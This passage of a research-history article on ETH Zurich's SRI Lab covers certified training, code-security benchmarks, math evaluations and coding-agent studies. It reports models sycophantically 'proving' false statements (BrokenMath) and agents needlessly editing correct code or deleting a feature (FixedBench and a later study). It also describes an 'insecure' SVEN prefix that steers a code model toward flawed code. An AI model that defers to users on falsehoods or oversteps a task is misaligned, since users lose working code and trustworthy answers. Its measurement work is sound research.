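| Boxes at ReLUs, exact sums | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues proved that with perfect optimization, strictly tighter bounds could never give a worse result. The trouble must therefore lie in the search for good weights, which takes small steps and needs each one to have a predictable effect. With DeepPoly, a tiny change in a weight can make a neuron switch from one lower bound to the other, which makes the training loss jump. Other tight bounds avoid these jumps but change in complicated ways as the weights change. Boxes have neither problem. Attempts to fix one of these problems in the tighter methods often made another worse.

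A later reply from the lab, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), evens out the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes. Most researchers have instead kept boxes and made them less strict. SABR, from the lab, puts a small box around the most damaging input it can find, so the box no longer covers all permitted changes. MTL-IBP, from another group, mixes the loss under attack with the loss from boxes:

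*L* = (1 − *τ*) *L*(attack) + *τ* *L*(boxes)

where *τ* sets the balance. Neither method bounds the true worst case during training. That does no harm to the guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

CTBENCH compared these methods under equal conditions and tuned each one carefully. Almost all of them improved on their published results, but for large changes the newer ones lost much of their lead over plain boxes. On digits with changes of up to 0.3, the best newer method's lead shrank from 0.52 percentage points to 0.15. For small changes to photographs, the lead remained large, at 64.4% against 56.0%. The table shows the method with the most certified images in each setting. TinyImageNet is a harder collection of small photographs.

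| Data | Largest change | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

The problem is close to solved for digits but not for photographs. Certified protection against changes of 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range, lowers ordinary accuracy on photographs by 37 percentage points. In that setting, the better of two adversarially trained networks kept 79% accuracy and withstood attacks on 42% of images, compared with 36% for the best certified network. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice for anyone who needs resistance to known attacks but not a proof.

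Boxes were still standard in 2026. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that all recent leading methods are built on them. Both this paper and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) try to transfer the strengths of adversarially trained networks to certifiable ones. Researchers are also still discussing how to compare methods, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

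### Limits of the guarantees

Some of the lost accuracy might come from the bounds themselves rather than from poor training. The lab investigated this in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers analyses that, like DeepPoly, enclose each ReLU separately in a convex shape, one without dents or holes. It proves that no such analysis can be exact on any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

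Considering several neurons together helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example in which two neurons can produce the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The following layers compute

|*u*₁ − 1| + |*u*₂ − 1|

which is at least 1 for every pair the neurons can produce. But any convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains the point halfway between them, (1, 1), where the formula gives 0. An analysis that encloses each layer in a convex shape therefore can't prove a minimum above 0. In other networks the error can be as large as one likes, and taking any fixed number of layers together does not prevent it.

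One can get around this by splitting the inputs into smaller regions and analysing each, or by adding neurons that leave the network's function unchanged but make it easier to analyse. The theorems also concern exact bounds, whereas a robustness proof only needs bounds tight enough to show that the label stays the same. An earlier result by Baader and others at the lab shows that for any continuous function, there is a network that approximates it and for which box analysis is almost exact, though it doesn't show how to find that network by training.

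Another objection is that many proofs assume exact numbers, while computers round most results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for images that a verifier from another group had declared safe. DeepPoly already accounted for rounding in its own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. A complete guarantee must also cover the computer that eventually runs the network, which may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result.

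Other groups were also working on neural network verification. As Baader and colleagues acknowledge, DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN, which another group published in 2018. Singh and colleagues had not compared DeepPoly with CROWN in their paper. α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN, has repeatedly won VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural network verifiers, since 2021, and the lab's MN-BaB came second in 2022. Both tools compute quick bounds, and if these fail to settle a case, they divide it into smaller cases and try again.

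With enough time, splitting can settle any case, but the time grows exponentially with the network's size. Linear bounds alone can handle larger networks. Jovanović and colleagues mention the certification of ResNet34, an image network with about 21 million weights. Randomized smoothing, a rival approach that runs the network on many noisy copies of an input, scales better still, but its guarantees are only probabilistic and every answer takes extra computation.

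Proving properties of language models is difficult partly because they have billions of weights or more. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a small change in brightness doesn't change which digit an image shows. A proof would also need the requirement written as a formula about output scores, and it's unclear how to do that for a requirement such as "give no dangerous advice".

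### A new name and a new company

The lab changed its name sometime between 2017 and late 2020. Vechev's PLDI biography still used the old name in 2017, and the new one first appears in the lab's news list in late 2020, in an item about a medal for Dimitrov's doctoral thesis.

In its citation for Vechev's 2019 Robin Milner award, ACM SIGPLAN mentioned his use of abstract interpretation to prove safety properties of neural networks, as well as JSNice and his earlier research on concurrent memory management and synchronization.

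In the 2021 round, Vechev won a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council for SafeAI, a project on certified safe, fair and robust artificial intelligence. Switzerland was then outside the EU's main research programme, and its government paid for such grants itself, so CTBENCH credits the SafeAI money to the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation.

In 2020, Vechev co-founded LatticeFlow, a spin-off that helps companies build and deploy reliable AI systems. It raised $2.8 million in January 2021 and later worked with the lab on COMPL-AI.

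Alongside its work on neural networks, the group released Silq, a programming language for quantum computers, in 2020 and presented it at PLDI. Silq automatically clears away temporary values, which could otherwise disturb the rest of a quantum computation.

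## Security and evaluation of language models, from 2023

Proofs like DeepPoly's are hard to extend to language models, and companies keep the weights of most leading models secret. From 2023, the lab therefore worked mostly on steering models that other organisations had built and measuring how they behave.

*Prompting Is Programming* (2023), by Luca Beurer-Kellner, Marc Fischer and Vechev, presented LMQL, a query language that links this work to the lab's background in programming languages. A programmer writes a prompt with gaps and sets conditions for each gap, such as requiring the answer to come from a fixed list. As the model generates text, LMQL blocks any word or part of a word that would break a condition, so the answer has the right form, though it may still be wrong.

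In the same year, Robin Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models can infer personal details, such as where someone lives, from ordinary Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

### SVEN: steering a model towards secure code

Language models trained on public code also learn its security flaws. Jingxuan He and Vechev tried to counteract this in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023). Their method, SVEN, leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns two short series of numbers, called prefixes, which influence the model's output as preceding text would. One prefix steers the model towards secure code, and the other steers it towards insecure code to show what an attacker could do with the same technique.

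He and Vechev trained the prefixes on about 800 pairs of functions, each from before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. Most of the code in a pair is identical, so the training treats the changed parts separately. It minimizes

*L* = *L*(prediction) + *w*₁ *L*(contrast) + *w*₂ *L*(drift)

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the balance. The first term trains each prefix to predict the changed code in its own version of the function. The second compares the two prefixes. For the secure version, it is

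*L*(contrast) = −∑ log [ *P*(*x*ₜ | secure) / (*P*(*x*ₜ | secure) + *P*(*x*ₜ | insecure)) ]

The sum runs over the changed pieces of code *x*ₜ and shrinks as they become more likely under the secure prefix than under the insecure one. The last term covers the unchanged code and penalizes any departure from the original model's predictions, which helps the model keep its general programming ability.

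He and Vechev tested SVEN on CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion weights. Without a prefix, 59.1% of its programs were secure. The secure prefix raised this to 92.3%, and the insecure one lowered it to 36.8%. The model remained about as good at ordinary programming problems.

These figures rely on a static analyser to decide which programs were secure, and such tools both miss flaws and raise false alarms. He and Vechev also measured security and correctness on different tasks, so a program could count as secure without working correctly. SVEN also needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only as an online service.

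### BaxBench: attacking the finished program

Mark Vero, Niels Mündler and colleagues measured both properties on the same programs in *BaxBench* (2025). They had models write complete web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle logins and stored data. Models must implement each of 28 scenarios in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks.

Each scenario specifies the addresses at which the backend accepts requests. The tests send requests to these addresses and can also inspect the server's files and the application's database and resource use. None of this depends on the programming language, so the same tests work in all six. The tests first check whether the backend does what the specification requires, then attack it. For example, a backend that returns files by name should serve only files from its own folder, but an attacker may request a name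 that leads to another folder. To test for this flaw, an exploit can plant a random string in a file outside the permitted folder and try to retrieve it.

A backend that returns the string is certainly insecure, but one that withstands the attack may still be vulnerable to another. The share of programs that withstand BaxBench's attacks is therefore an upper limit on the share that is secure. AI2 has the opposite limitation: it can prove that a network is robust, but a failed proof doesn't show that the network isn't robust.

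The best model in the original tests produced working backends for 60% of the tasks. No model produced backends that both worked and withstood the attacks for more than 35% of them. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

LogicStar's *Introducing BaxBench* (2025) reported that models avoided more flaws when the prompt specified exactly which attacks to expect, but that some of their applications then stopped working. LogicStar, a spin-off from the lab that helped create the benchmark, called this a "big opportunity" for its own repair tools. It therefore has a commercial interest in the result, but the benchmark is public, so anyone can rerun the attacks.

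### Generating the tests automatically

Security experts needed about three hours to build each BaxBench scenario. Public tests also lose their value if they enter the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) therefore used language models to write new scenarios, tests and exploits. Each scenario took about two hours and less than $4 of computing, plus about 15 minutes of human checking.

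One model invents an application and writes its specification, and several others write sample solutions. The first model then writes functional tests. When a sample fails a test, either one may be at fault. The system first lets the model repair the samples from their error logs. The model can't see the test code at this stage, so it can't tailor the samples to a faulty test. The system then compares the results across all samples before changing a test.

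For each exploit, the system needs a vulnerable and a safe version of the same program, like the pairs SVEN learned from. To make them, it takes a sample and either fixes or introduces the vulnerability, working from a description of the flaw rather than the exploit's code. The system accepts the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the safe one.

Von Arx and colleagues checked the method on BaxBench's own 28 scenarios. The new functional tests agreed with the experts' tests on 80.9% of the solutions, and some of the disagreements exposed mistakes in BaxBench. The new exploits flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure than the original exploits did, but missed 164 insecure programs that the originals had caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored as plain text. A manual review of all 71 new exploits found only one that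 was wrong. The review also found that attacks that exhaust a server's resources were often unfair in both sets, because the specifications did not set limits. The main results therefore leave these attacks out.

To check whether models do better on tests they helped write, von Arx and colleagues built another 40 scenarios with different models. They found no such advantage, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

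The lab's new benchmark, AutoBaxBench, has 40 scenarios. The best model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote working backends for 83% of the tasks, but only 36% were also secure. On the hardest ten scenarios, it produced working code 83% of the time, but the secure share fell to 25%.

Newer figures come from outside the lab. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reported Ilya Kabanov's July test of four models on 200 tasks, which the security company Checkmarx funded. Endor Labs, another security company, tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September on tasks based on past security flaws. In October, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reported a run of BaxBench's 28 scenarios in a single framework. Of the backends produced, 26 worked, and 17 of those withstood every attack.

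| Test | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, best scores in original paper | 60% | 35% |
| BaxBench without resource attacks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench without resource attacks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% |
| Kabanov's test, four models, July 2026 | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 87% | 37% |
| BaxBench in one framework, October 2026 | 93% | 61% |

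Models have become much better at writing working code. Security has improved on BaxBench, but part of the rise from 35% to 60% comes from dropping the resource attacks. On the other tests, most working programs still had a security flaw. These figures don't measure how often everyday AI-written code is insecure, because the test tasks were chosen to make security mistakes likely.

### Mathematics that models have not seen

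Contamination also affects mathematics tests. In *MathArena* (2025), Mislav Balunović, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues reduced the risk by testing models on problems from new competitions soon after the problems came out. They evaluated over 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions and confirmed that contamination had inflated scores on older benchmarks. Some risk remains because a competition may unknowingly reuse an idea that is already online.

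A correct final answer can hide poor reasoning, so the group also examined complete proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues had human experts grade language models' proofs for the six problems of that spring's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. By July 2025, a model from OpenAI and another from Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

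MathArena has kept growing, and a Stanford AIMS Lab page that collects the benchmark's results lists 1,734 items. For problems with a final answer, MathArena compares the model's answer with the correct one. For proofs, judges score each criterion separately. The research has also moved beyond whether proofs are correct. *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, a 2026 paper by Petrov and colleagues listed by INSAIT, is about what else makes a proof good.

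*BrokenMath* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, measures a different weakness, the tendency of models to go along with the user, known as sycophancy. When a user asks for a proof of a false statement, a model may produce a convincing but flawed argument. Petrov and colleagues took theorems from advanced competitions and used a language model to change each one into a plausible false statement, which an expert then checked. A model passes if it recognizes that the statement is false.

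GPT-5, the best model in the original test, "proved" the false statement 29% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so about 70% of the time. Asking DeepSeek to check the statement first roughly halved its rate. All these models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The test also covers only false statements that look reasonable, and a model that fails may have missed the error rather than deferred to the user. A single failure rate can't separate these explanations, though comparing results on problems of different difficulty can help.

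### Coding agents that do too much

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a project's files and run its programs. Developers often give agents a file named AGENTS.md, which describes the project and how to work on it. More than 60,000 public projects have one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help.

The lab ran four agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. Files that the agents generated lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The lab initially reported that context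 files generally reduce success, a stronger claim than these results support.

Generated files had a clearer effect on cost, raising it by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other. The agents followed the instructions and therefore ran more tests and read more files. For example, they used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the project's structure did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and limiting handwritten ones to instructions that the agent can't find elsewhere.

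The evidence on running time and output is mixed. Osmani's *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* describes a study by Lulla and colleagues where an AGENTS.md file cut the median running time by 29% and the agent's output by 17% over 124 code changes. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable benefit to success rates, but it covered only three Python projects and could not rule out a gain of several percentage points. A file may be more useful for rarer programming languages, which the model has learned less about.

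Another study gave agents bug reports for problems that someone had already fixed. In March 2026, SRI Lab announced that agents try to "fix" correct code over half the time. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), the full paper, gives a range of 35% to 65%, depending on the model. The March test and the paper used different tasks and partly different models. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 24% of cases in the March test but in 60.5% in the paper, so "over half" does not hold in both tests even for one model.

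The paper's benchmark, FixedBench, contains 200 tasks with the correct repair already in place. Agents may edit tests and documentation, but any other change counts as a failure. How often they passed depended heavily on their instructions:

| Instruction | Code left alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Code left alone, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
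| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling an agent to reproduce the bug did not help unless the prompt also explicitly allowed it to leave the code unchanged. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to think made no significant difference. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training causes the unnecessary edits, because it mostly rewards models for tasks that need a change. The results fit this explanation, but the team did not test it by training a model differently.

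The best prompt also made the agents more likely to leave faulty code alone. On 150 tasks where an earlier repair was wrong, Sonnet did so 71% of the time with only the bug report and 81% with that prompt. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77% to 94%. The agents had trouble telling a good repair from a bad one, and the prompt mostly shifted them towards doing nothing.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Fixed or Deleted?*, a November 2026 study from outside the lab, had agents review and fix five correct code changes, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the agents received reports from a separate checking tool, which found nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five changes are too few for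 a reliable rate, and telling an agent to "fix" something encourages edits. Still, the contrast suggests that agents can leave correct code alone when they have outside evidence that it is correct.

### From benchmarks to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets broad legal duties, such as robustness and fairness, but doesn't specify how to measure them in a language model. In 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and the spin-off LatticeFlow published COMPL-AI to provide a way to do so. It derives technical requirements from six principles behind the Act and assigns benchmarks to each requirement. A robustness benchmark, for example, can check whether typing errors or changes of wording affect a model's answers. The researchers tested 12 language models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety and fairness.

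One objection is that test scores can't establish whether a company meets its legal duties. Compliance also depends on how the company uses a model, what records it keeps and who supervises the system. A benchmark can't show, for example, whether a hospital has trained its staff to overrule a model's advice, and the Act does not say what score would be enough. The COMPL-AI paper presents its work as a first technical interpretation, not a legal verdict, and acknowledges that some requirements lack good tests. Although a high score doesn't establish compliance, the scores can still expose problems that a company should investigate.

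LatticeFlow sells assessments of AI systems, so it benefits if customers and regulators treat such scores as evidence. The benchmark code is public, so others can check the measurements, but choosing which test represents which duty is still a matter of judgement.

### INSAIT and the newer companies

INSAIT opened in Sofia in 2022 in partnership with ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's other federal institute of technology. Vechev is its scientific director. INSAIT and the lab share much of their research on mathematics, and Bulgaria's education ministry partly funded MathArena through its support for INSAIT. INSAIT also develops BgGPT, a family of language models for Bulgarian.

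The SRI Lab has six spin-offs, three of which have been acquired. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, who created LMQL, co-founded Invariant Labs with Vechev to protect AI agents from attacks. Its software applies rules to an agent's actions, much as LMQL applies conditions to a model's output. A rule might stop an agent from sending email after reading an untrusted message. Snyk, which already owned DeepCode, bought the company in 2025.

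NetFabric uses AI to monitor computer networks. Its chief executive and co-founder is Benjamin Bichsel, a former doctoral student at the lab whose prizewinning thesis was about quantum programming.

LogicStar builds agents that find and repair bugs. Its staff include Raychev, who developed JSNice, and Mark Müller, who worked on neural network certification. Both co-authored the lab's two studies of coding agents. In a post on 12 November 2026, LogicStar described how it decides whether to accept an agent's code. It splits the decision into narrow checks and applies fixed rules to the results, with stricter rules for changes that could do more damage. A person steps in only when the agent gets stuck.
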